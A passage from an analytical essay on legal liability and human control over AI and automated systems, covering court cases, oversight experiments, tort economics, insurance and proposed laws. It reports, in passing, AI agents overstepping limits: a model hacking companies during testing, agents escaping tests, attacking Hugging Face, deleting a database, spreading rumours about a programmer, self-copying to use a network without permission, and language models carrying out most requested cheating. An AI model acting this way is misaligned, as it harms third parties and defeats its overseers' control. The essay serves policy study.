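In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the net compensatory damages. If the court based that limit on Tesla's share, the punitive award would fall to about $129 million.

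The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, supports Tesla in the appeal, which it lists as pending. It objects to making manufacturers adopt "non-standard automotive features". If the court agrees, a manufacturer may be safe from such claims as long as its rivals leave out the same safety features, and more drivers will have to answer alone.

### Horizon and the sub-postmasters

The clearest case of answerability without control involved Horizon, a non-AI accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK's state-owned Post Office. The Post Office installed it in its branches from 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches. Their contract required them to cover any losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and all losses caused by their assistants. The Post Office treated this as a duty to repay whatever shortfall Horizon showed. A later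 contract made them liable for almost any loss, whether or not they had been careless.

A sub-postmaster could count the cash in the till but could not inspect how Horizon had calculated the amount that should be there. She also could not dispute a shortfall on the system, and had to pay it or accept it as a debt before the branch could start its next accounting period. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a screen froze while someone was recording an £8,000 transfer, and pressing the key again made Horizon record the transfer four times. The accounts then showed £24,000 missing, although that money had never existed.

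In 2019 the High Court ruled on *Bates v Post Office*, a claim by more than 500 sub-postmasters. The judge, Peter Fraser, held that the Post Office had misread the original contract and that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. Fujitsu and the Post Office therefore had most of the control over the figures, but the sub-postmasters had to pay for the shortfalls.

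Between 1999 and 2015 prosecutors, usually the Post Office itself, obtained more than 900 convictions in cases linked to Horizon. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and sub-postmasters had little access to such evidence. To keep their branches open, some had signed accounts they knew did not balance, and they then pleaded guilty to false accounting. A criminal conviction is normally the best legal evidence of control, and these sub-postmasters did choose to sign. But they had not caused the shortfalls that led them to sign. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024.

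Sub-postmasters controlled part of the process. They handled the cash, and some real shortfalls came from mistakes at the counter. This made it easier for the Post Office to blame them for every shortfall.

### How well people supervise AI

Unlike the sub-postmasters, who could not see inside Horizon, reviewers of AI advice can often see the case for themselves, and lawmakers have relied on them to catch mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people generally could not provide the oversight the policies expected, and that the policies made flawed software look safer than it was. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a particular form of oversight worked before they relied on it.

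Experiments with newer AI support his doubts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, and they could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. These doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

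The averages cover all six cases. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the doctors scored about 23 percentage points lower on those. They had formal authority, training and over twelve minutes per case, but no indication of which suggestions to distrust. The experiment compared bad advice with good advice, so it does not show whether doctors would do better with no advice.

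In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates with or without help from a simulated AI system. People who had no AI, or an AI without racial preferences, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people chose its preferred candidates up to 90% of the time. The participants were not hiring for real jobs and might have taken more care if they had been. Still, the AI's preferences changed their choices, even though they formally made every one.

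### What people ask machines to do

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied people who instruct a machine instead of reviewing its work. Participants saw ten die rolls and received one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by lying. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 597 and 801 people, and got similar results.

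| How participants reported the rolls | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told a program which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data for a program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Someone who turned the dial to profit controlled the total without having to specify any lie. The program raised individual rolls at random until they added up to the target, so the participant did not control the separate reports. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they don't have to say so explicitly, although their questions about participants' feelings produced no clear pattern.

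A manager might tell an AI agent to collect as much unpaid debt as possible, and the agent might then threaten customers illegally. Investigators may find no instruction to threaten anyone, but a person may still have influenced what happened. The manager may have chosen a vague goal because it could produce results that he would not have ordered explicitly.

In further experiments, participants wrote instructions to either a person or a language model. They requested cheating about equally often from both in the die game, and slightly more often from the model in a game about declaring taxable income. People and models differed more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models carried out about 60% to 95%.

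These were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current ones may behave differently. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, reduced the cheating most. But the person asking for the cheating is unlikely to add such a ban, so someone else would have to build it in.

Employees who refuse improper orders give a company a control that is not written into its procedures. If the company replaces them with AI agents that usually obey, it may lose that control without anyone deciding to give it up.

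### When a named person makes a difference

The refusals are also evidence that a person in the process can be effective. The human agents in these games knew exactly what the instruction was and what honest behaviour would be. They had one simple task, enough time to do it, and the ability to refuse.

In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, software rated the risk in each woman's scans. One radiologist read most scans, two read those with the highest risk, and radiologists decided which women to call back for tests. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every scan without AI. The rate of false alarms hardly changed, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

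The trial did not test the software alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added. But it does show that people can work well with AI that directs their attention to difficult cases and reduces their workload. Many companies would instead use the saved time to give each reviewer more cases.

A reviewer needs a manageable workload as well as the information, authority and time that Artzt and deVadoss call for. Too little to do can be as harmful as too much. Vasquez had to watch for rare emergencies on a familiar route, and the NTSB notes that people are consistently very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber's second crew member and attention alerts addressed this problem more directly than another warning to concentrate would have.

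### What a "human in the loop" rule can show

The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These requirements are sensible and go beyond naming a responsible person. But they do not mention time, and the Act sets no general limit on how many cases one person may review.

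If a company complies with a rule like this, an outsider can infer that somebody had formal authority and probably some relevant knowledge, but not that this person studied the case in question or would have noticed a mistake in it. Finding that out takes a test with planted errors. For the same reason, a reviewer's signature on a harmful decision is weak evidence that the reviewer was to blame for it.

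Uber's procedures required drivers to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, and banned phones. Supervisors could have seen from the video, before anyone died, that drivers were not always ready to take over, even though the rules alone implied that they were. An inspector of a lending or benefits office could make a similar check without access to the software by dividing the hours reviewers worked by the number of decisions they signed.

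## Does making someone pay bring control back to them?

Defenders of liability can argue that making companies pay gets them to take more control before the next accident, even if a judgment against a company proves little about who had control on the day of the harm. A bank that expects to pay for its lending software's mistakes has a reason to test the software, limit what it may do and give reviewers enough time. Several US senators from both parties made this argument for holding makers and users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they thought liability would give these companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents.

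### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the argument its economic form in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He thought accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay for an accident, meaning the party who could have avoided it at the lowest cost.

Suppose a hotel chain's AI booking agent sometimes charges guests twice, which costs $90,000 a year in total. The developer could prevent this by adding a confirmation step for $20,000 a year. The hotels could have staff check every bill for $70,000. Guests could check their own statements, but that would take time worth $150,000. The developer is the cheapest cost avoider, and if it has to pay for the errors, it will spend $20,000 to save $90,000.

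If the hotels have to pay instead, they might offer the developer $40,000 to add the step, and both would be better off. Who has to pay therefore matters most when the parties cannot easily bargain. A small hotel chain may have no influence over a large developer, and a stranger harmed by an agent has no contract with anyone.

In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed asking which party is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. This is close to asking who has causal control, since it concerns both knowledge and the ability to choose. If courts applied the test accurately, liability would be good evidence of who could have reduced the risk. But the cheapest avoider may not be able to prevent much harm. If every precaution in the hotel example cost more than $90,000, one party would still be the cheapest avoider, but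 it would make sense for that party to pay for the errors and leave the agent unchanged.

With AI agents, the cheapest avoider can change from one task to the next. *Acting with AI* (2026) starts from the problem that the user may not have fully chosen the steps that led to a harm, and the developer may not have specifically foreseen them. It separates "pure tool use", "collaborative planning" and "autonomous drift". It would leave pure tool use to ordinary product law and apply the control test for independent contractors to collaborative planning. This makes sense in Calabresi's terms, because a user who helps plan the steps can easily object to a bad one, while a user whose agent has drifted may not know about it.

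### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. His answer depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability that the barge would break loose (P) and the resulting loss (L). An owner must take the precaution if B < P × L. Hand held the owner partly responsible because someone should have been aboard during working hours.

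Economists usually compare a precaution's cost with how much it reduces the expected loss, since a precaution rarely removes a risk entirely. Suppose a company's AI agent has a 5% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm, and requiring a person to approve its payments would cut this to 1%. The expected loss falls from $50,000 to $10,000. If the approvals cost $30,000, the company should introduce them. If they cost $60,000, a company without them is not negligent, even though it could have prevented most of the risk. So a company that escapes liability for negligence may have had plenty of control that it was reasonable not to use.

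Courts usually ask what a reasonable person would have done, and seldom do this arithmetic. Still, liability can change what organisations do. In the mid-1980s, after costly malpractice claims, Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring patients under anaesthetic, including a requirement that an anaesthetist be present throughout. Serious accidents became rarer, although better equipment probably helped too.

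The hospitals had two advantages that an AI developer may lack. They knew which precautions would help, and anaesthesia changed slowly enough that they could still learn from old claims. A jury did not decide until 2025 how much Tesla should pay for a crash in 2019. In that time, a developer that replaces its main model twice a year would have released a dozen models.

### Firms that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages does not fully deter a firm that would be unable to pay what a court would award. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed such firms, which are called judgment-proof, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

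Suppose a firm's AI agent has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and spending $0.5 million on extra care would cut that chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $2 million to $1 million. The care costs less than the expected harm it prevents, so the firm owes that care under the Hand formula.

But the firm has only $20 million in assets. Under strict liability, it expects to pay 2% of $20 million, or $0.4 million, without the care and $0.2 million with it. It would have to spend $0.5 million to save $0.2 million, so it skips the care. It would take the care only if it had more than $50 million to lose.

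A negligence rule gives such firms a somewhat stronger incentive, because a firm that takes due care owes nothing if the harm happens anyway. It avoids the whole expected payment by spending $0.5 million.

| Firm's assets | Saving from care under strict liability | Saving from care under negligence | Does it spend the $0.5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $0.2 million | $0.4 million | No, under either rule |
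| $30 million | $0.3 million | $0.6 million | Only under negligence |
| $60 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million | Yes, under both rules |

These figures assume that a court can tell whether the firm took care. But the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, argues in a summary of its model bill on strict liability that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when only a few laboratories have information about the relevant design, training and safety choices. If the institute is right, negligence loses most of its advantage in the table. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) also argued that creators of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for the harm they cause.

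Large developers can pay for most accidents but not the worst ones, which no company could cover. For example, a developer worth $500 billion could not pay the full damages for a disaster that cost $5 trillion. Weil has therefore proposed elsewhere that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become uninsurable disasters. The developer would then pay for part of the larger risk while it still had the money. To set the award, a jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and its estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

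### Insurance

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive to take care. If the firm with $20 million in assets bought full cover, a fair premium would be $2 million a year without the extra care and $1 million with it. An insurer that can check whether the firm takes the extra care can offer the lower premium if it does. The firm would then save $1 million by spending $0.5 million, the same trade-off society faces. An insurer that can't check must charge the same premium either way, so the firm has no financial reason to be careful.

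The firm would not normally choose to buy this policy, because without insurance it expects to pay only $0.4 million. Lawmakers would have to require insurance, as they do for drivers, and insurers would have to be willing to sell it.

Some insurers have instead moved to exclude AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liability for AI tools. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

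A business that loses its insurance has to bear the risk itself. This should make a wealthy company more careful, but it leaves a poor one unable to pay damages and its victims without compensation.

Other insurers have begun to sell cover made for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. Such policies could give a company information it would not otherwise have collected. For example, an assessor might find that a shop's chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly, and after an update the figure might drop to 85%. The shop would need both measurements to make a claim, and could also use them to decide when to switch the chatbot off.

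Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one model may serve thousands of their customers. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $1 million each, and every customer has a 1% chance of a total loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million. If all the customers use the same model and a faulty update would harm them all at once, the insurer faces a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer.

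### Contracts that move the bill

A developer can also pass the cost of an accident on to its customers. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that limits on liability, indemnities (promises to cover someone else's loss) and similar contract terms distance the makers of AI products from the harm those products cause. The Future of Life Institute also complains that developers use contracts with other businesses to push responsibility onto smaller firms.

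Suppose a clinic pays $50,000 a year for an AI scheduling agent, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. The agent has a 10% chance of cancelling urgent appointments and causing $2 million of harm. The developer could remove the risk for $40,000, which would prevent an expected loss of $200,000. But because of the cap, the developer's own expected loss is only 10% of $50,000, or $5,000, so it leaves the risk in place. If the harm occurs, the clinic has to pay for nearly all of it, even though it cannot repair the model.

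If the clinic understood the risk, it could offer to pay for the repair or choose another supplier. But it may not be able to tell which suppliers are safe, and every supplier may insist on a similar cap. The cap does not normally bind injured patients, who never signed the contract. They could try to sue the developer directly, but they would have to prove what went wrong inside its system.

Tschider adds that the customer's own staff can help protect the developer. Defendants in product cases have long blamed accidents on human error, and a person "in the loop" gives them more chances to do so. Some contracts require customers to supervise AI that they cannot understand. The clinic's receptionist might then be in much the same position as the sub-postmasters who had to answer for Horizon's figures. Tschider wants to shift liability to the people outside the loop, who select the data and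 design, train and test the system.

Contracts can also move the cost toward the party with more control. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistants if the customers use the products' built-in safeguards. Microsoft pays for the part of the risk that its engineers can reduce, and customers lose the protection if they switch off the filters, which they control.

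### When nobody knows how to take care

A company can only take precautions that exist, even if it is wealthy, uninsured and has no contract protecting it from liability. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, states that "no one knows how" to keep humans reliably in control of the most capable AI systems. It cites, among other evidence, Google's disclosure that its AI model Gemini hacked three companies during testing in May. Google is rich enough to pay for such accidents and has a reputation to lose, so it already had strong reasons to prevent them. The threat of liability may have made such accidents rarer, but it did not stop them.

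Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties. Suppose each task a company's agents run earns $300 in profit and causes an average of $500 in harm to strangers, and there is no known way to make the tasks safer. Under negligence, the company may owe nothing, because it took every reasonable precaution. A victim would have to argue that it was careless to run the tasks at all. Under strict liability, the company must pay for the harm, so it loses an average of $200 per task and stops.

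A strong point in favour of strict liability is therefore that it gives the company a reason to use its control over deployment when it has no control over the act. But if each task earned $700, the company would pay the $500, keep $200 and carry on. Economists would regard this as a success, since the benefits exceed the harm and the victims are compensated. Yet the company would be treating the harm as an operating expense, and would have no more control over its agents than before.

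The company would also have a reason to look for new precautions. It pays $5 million a year in damages, so it would be willing to spend $2 million on research that halved the harm in the first year. A duty to pay can lead a company to fund the search for a method of control, but the search may fail. The company may also prefer to spend the money on lawyers or on hiding what its agents did, if these reduce its payments more cheaply.

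### The EU's definition of control

Some recent laws are meant to attach liability to control from the start. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

Under the previous directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. This rule suited products that stay the same after sale better than software that keeps changing. The new Directive keeps the defence but removes it for some defects that arise while the product is within the "manufacturer's control". These include defects caused by software updates or by the lack of updates needed to keep the product safe.

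The definition of control is broad. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises changes to the product, or if it can supply updates, itself or through somebody else. Suppose a company sells a robot lawnmower in 2027 and can update it over the internet. In 2029 somebody discovers that the mower cannot recognise a new kind of garden hose and may throw pieces of it at people. If the company sends no update and a piece injures a neighbour, the company cannot argue in its defence that the mower was safe in 2027.

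This comes closer to measuring causal control than most liability rules do, because the company could have changed the mower. But the company controlled only how the mower behaves in general. It could not have stopped the mower in that garden on that afternoon, and it falls within the definition even if nobody at the company has heard of the problem. Under a separate rule in the Directive, a manufacturer generally escapes liability if the scientific and technical knowledge available while it had control did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may remove this defence. If a state does, manufacturers are liable there even for defects that nobody could have discovered, so a judgment against them is weaker evidence of control.

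The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, so it would not compensate a business like PocketOS for its lost database or the gardener for a wrongly refused loan. It also applies only to products, so it fits poorly when agents escape from a test before anyone has sold them. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents have intensified the debate about who should answer for harm during testing. In it, Jahangir and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps left by a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove. The European Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025.

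In the United States, the Future of Life Institute has drafted another model bill, which would treat developers of the most advanced AI models as manufacturers unless somebody else has substantially altered the model. That exception ties liability to control. But the bill would also allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the full amount from any one of the responsible firms. If a shop caused 90% of a harm and went bankrupt, the developer that caused 10% might have to pay for all of it. This protects the victim but makes the payment a poor guide to who caused the harm.

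### Self-driving cars in Britain

British law separates who should pay first from who was driving. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must generally compensate the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

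The insurer's duty to pay does not show that it controlled the car. The Act lets a victim get paid without first working out how the car made its decision, and it leaves that investigation to the insurer, which has the money and expertise to pursue it. The insurer may refuse to cover the policyholder's own injuries if the policyholder failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. In that case, the policyholder loses protection because of something they could control.

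Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the "user-in-charge" (the person who would otherwise be the driver) is not guilty of criminal offences that arise from how an authorised car drives itself, such as speeding or running a red light. A company called the authorised self-driving entity must answer to the regulator for the driving. The user must still insure the car and take over when it issues a valid request, and loses the immunity once the time allowed for taking over has run out.

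This arrangement avoids making the person in the seat a moral crumple zone, as long as that time is realistic. The immunity applies only to cars that the government has authorised as safe enough to drive themselves, so a safety driver in an unapproved test car, like Vasquez in Tempe, would not have it. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody can yet say how well the arrangement works.

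In a policy brief, the European technology policy think tank interface describes Britain's approach to self-driving cars as a valuable parallel for AI agents. The comparison is most useful for agents that do one well-defined job. A regulator can test how a car behaves at junctions and in rain, and can withdraw its authorisation if it drives badly. A general-purpose agent might negotiate a lease and then edit a payroll file. It has no equivalent of a driving test, and users have far more influence over what it tries to do than a passenger has over how a car brakes.

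### The SAFE AI Act draft

In November 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. A discussion draft followed in December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

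If Congress passed the SAFE clause, a judgment under it would be evidence that the developer lacked one kind of control, because the clause would apply when a model did something its developer had not intended. California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, and the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would let victims recover without proving "absence of human control". The SAFE clause goes further by making the unintended act a reason to hold the developer liable.

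The draft combines payment with direct oversight to create control. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. A federal agency could require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". These powers would help with both main weaknesses of liability. An evaluator can require care from a firm that is too poor for damages to deter, and the agency can limit growth even when nobody knows how to control a more capable model. But most measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

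Other American proposals would make AI developers easier or harder to sue. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would remove some of the obstacles that outsiders face when they sue a developer, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). According to VentureBeat, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would have protected developers from lawsuits if they disclosed how they train and test their models, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals would have stayed responsible for their judgment. Disclosures would give a doctor more knowledge, which is part of control. But a doctor who learns from them that a diagnostic model is unreliable for children can only stop using it on children, while the protected developer has less reason to fix it.

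### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

All these laws assume that a victim can find a developer, manufacturer or insurer to pay. Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have proposed a framework that also covers AI systems with no identifiable owner. They compare AI systems with dogs and their wild relatives, and sort them by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are. The examples in the table come from Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), an interview with Weinstock, and from Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

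| Type | Danger | Is there an owner to hold accountable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | New York City's chatbot, which told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

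The framework is useful for deciding which rules a system needs. Ordinary lawsuits are probably enough for a low-risk chatbot with an owner, but they are no help against an agent with no owner to sue. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent that doesn't identify its owner, and that a shop could let unknown agents browse but not buy.

A collar lets the bank identify whom to sue if the agent steals, but it does not prevent the theft. The shop's rule prevents an unwanted purchase no matter who owns the agent, even if the owner is bankrupt or has lost control of it.

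The framework blurs this distinction because it measures answerability and control on one scale. Weinstock defines domesticity as an agent's relationship to a responsible party "or how much you can control the AI system". Farrar presents the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but those agents had an owner, OpenAI, which was answerable for them even though it could not control them. None of the four types describes that combination.

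Animal law has a better category, the keeper of a wild animal. In English and American common law, someone who keeps a wolf is strictly liable if it hurts somebody, however strong the cage was. Courts traditionally held a dog's owner strictly liable only if the owner knew the dog was dangerous, though many American states have dropped this condition. Under the traditional rule, a judgment against a dog's owner was evidence that he knew of the danger, whereas a judgment against a wolf's keeper was evidence only that he kept a wolf. In July, OpenAI was much more like the keeper of an escaped wolf than like a village with wild wolves nearby.

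### Which AI did it?

Hugging Face did not at first know whose agents had attacked it (SecureWorld, *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs*, 2026). In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that such problems will become common. In their opening example, a person lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one that authorised the connection.

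Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification, one of which, "thin" identity, connects an AI's action to the human behind it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Courts need this connection before they can consider whether that person was careless. But holding that person liable is often not enough. The person may be dead, abroad, hard to find or without assets to collect. Even a careful and solvent owner may not know what the agent is trying to do, and watching every step would use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

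Arbel and colleagues compare an AI agent to a shop employee who goes on a murderous rampage. The employer should pay if it ignored warning signs, but it would be perverse if the law could punish only the employer, because the employee knows his own plans and can prevent the killing by not doing it. An AI agent may similarly be the cheapest cost avoider. Arbel and colleagues claim only that a competent agent will take a penalty into account if the penalty makes its goals harder to achieve, which does not require the agent to be conscious or morally guilty.

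To penalise the right agent, the law needs "thick" identity, a way of sorting AI systems into lasting units with stable and coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company for this purpose, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its official acts would need a secure digital certificate. An AI manager would hold the certificate and could give other AI systems limited permission to use it. If one of these systems caused harm, the A-corp would pay damages and have less money for computing power, so its managers would have a reason to give permission only to systems they trusted. Badly run A-corps would eventually run out of money.

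The proposal is a serious attempt to put the penalty where the decision is made, but it depends on agents having goals that last long enough for a fine to matter. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to finish one job and would have had little use for savings. Agents can also do harm without a certificate. An agent needs one to sign a lease, but not to guess a password. The law would not automatically treat a break-in committed without a certificate as the A-corp's act, so investigators would again have to find out who sent the agent.

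An A-corp could also be judgment-proof. With $20 million in assets, it would have the same reason as Shavell's firm to skip the $0.5 million of care. Lawmakers could require it to hold more capital or buy insurance. Arbel and colleagues would also let the law hold its human owners responsible for harm the owners could reasonably have prevented.

If the owners could not have prevented the harm, the A-corp alone would pay. Liability might then match control quite well, because the AI systems that made the decisions would also lose the resources. A court could identify the defendant, establish that it had chosen the harmful act and collect full damages, even if no human had been in charge.

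## When does the question "who is liable?" hide a loss of human control?

Courts decide one case at a time, so a court can establish who must pay for a wrongly refused loan or a hacked server without considering whether people still control lending or computing as a whole. If AI systems made most of the decisions in an economy and each system belonged to a solvent company, courts could name a liable party for every unlawful act even if people had very little say in how the economy developed.

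### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence in this way for good, without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people's work and thought.
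3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The damage spreads between systems. A company can use economic power to change the law, for example, and the new law can bring it more economic power.
6. If several systems drift together, people may become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even enough to stay alive.

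Governments depend on human work, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without that dependence. A government that wants to crush a peaceful protest needs police officers who will turn up, and it pays them from taxes on people who could go on strike. It therefore has to keep much of the population reasonably content, even between elections. If machines did the policing and AI companies paid most of the taxes, the government could ignore the same people and lose very little. Political scientists have long argued that something similar happens in some oil-rich states, which can fund themselves without taxing their citizens heavily and so need their consent less.

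Anyone who keeps people involved is then at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose two insurers each receive 500,000 claims a year. One lets an AI system settle them, while the other has a person read each claim for twenty minutes, which costs $12 a claim, or $6 million a year. The second insurer will lose business to the first unless the reading prevents $6 million of mistakes or customers will pay extra for it. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries to face the same pressure, so they doubt that laws requiring human oversight would be enough on their own.

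Every AI system in this account may do exactly what its owner wants, so making individual systems more obedient would not solve the problem. Shareholders could still own the companies, voters could still elect the parliament and judges could still sign the judgments. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the whole society would have kept formal authority but lost real authority.

Institutions have reasons to serve people besides needing their work. Pensioners do little paid work but have a lot of political influence in most democracies because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that working people still count the votes and pay out the pensions, and that most of these workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has yet seen a state where machines do that work, so their argument remains a forecast.

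### A hundred tyre shops

Suppose a hundred shops sell car tyres in one region, and each has an AI agent that resets its prices every few minutes. The agents have learned that someone searching from the roadside at night will pay almost anything, so a driver with a flat tyre now pays $70 more at night than in the daytime. No owner asked for this, and most dislike it. Any owner can switch off her own agent in ten seconds.

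Each shop makes $40,000 a year in profit. An owner who switched off her agent would save its $5,000 fee, but she would have to set prices by hand, and shops with agents would undercut her within minutes. This would cost her $60,000 a year if all her rivals kept their agents, and proportionately less if some of them switched theirs off too.

| Shops that switch off | Yearly profit of each shop that does so |
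|---|---|
| 1 | –$15,000 |
| 26 | About $0 |
| 51 | About $15,000 |
| 100 | $45,000 |

If all hundred owners switched off their agents, each would be $5,000 better off. An owner who does it alone will eventually go out of business. The owners would struggle to keep a promise to act together, because any shop that secretly kept its agent could undercut the rest. A lawyer might advise them not to make the promise, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals about how they set prices. *Human empowerment in an AI society* describes the general pattern, in which every participant loses power at once and the system settles into a state that none of them wanted, like nations stuck in an arms race.

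Chockler and Halpern's measure quantifies how little each owner matters. Suppose night-time prices would fall only if more than half of the shops stopped using agents. Fifty other shops would have to stop before one owner's decision to stop lowered prices, so each owner's degree of responsibility for the region's prices is 1/51, or about 2%.

On paper, each owner fully controls the deployment of her agent, though she doesn't control any particular price. She can always switch her agent off, but doing so hardly changes what stranded drivers pay. A legislature could ban the night-time surcharge or make all the shops switch off their agents on the same day. So someone may still control the whole market, but the hundred owners whom a customer could sue do not.

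### Answerable for what nobody saw

Every sale in the region still has a liable owner. If an agent sells a cracked tyre as new while the owner is asleep, she will have to compensate the buyer.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, apply this kind of answerability broadly, arguing that a business cannot excuse itself by saying that its agent was unpredictable. Agents have exceeded their instructions in several well-known incidents, so a business ought now, they say, to foresee this risk. They also believe that staff in most organisations use agents that nobody has approved, often without the directors' knowledge. They argue that a director ought to know about harm from such an agent, whether or not the director does.

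If courts accept this, a director could be answerable for an agent that he did not choose, whose actions he never saw, and which he could not switch off because he did not know it was running. His only control would have come earlier, when he could have required staff to report the software they used. It is reasonable to expect that of a director, but it gives him much less control than directing the agent's actions would.

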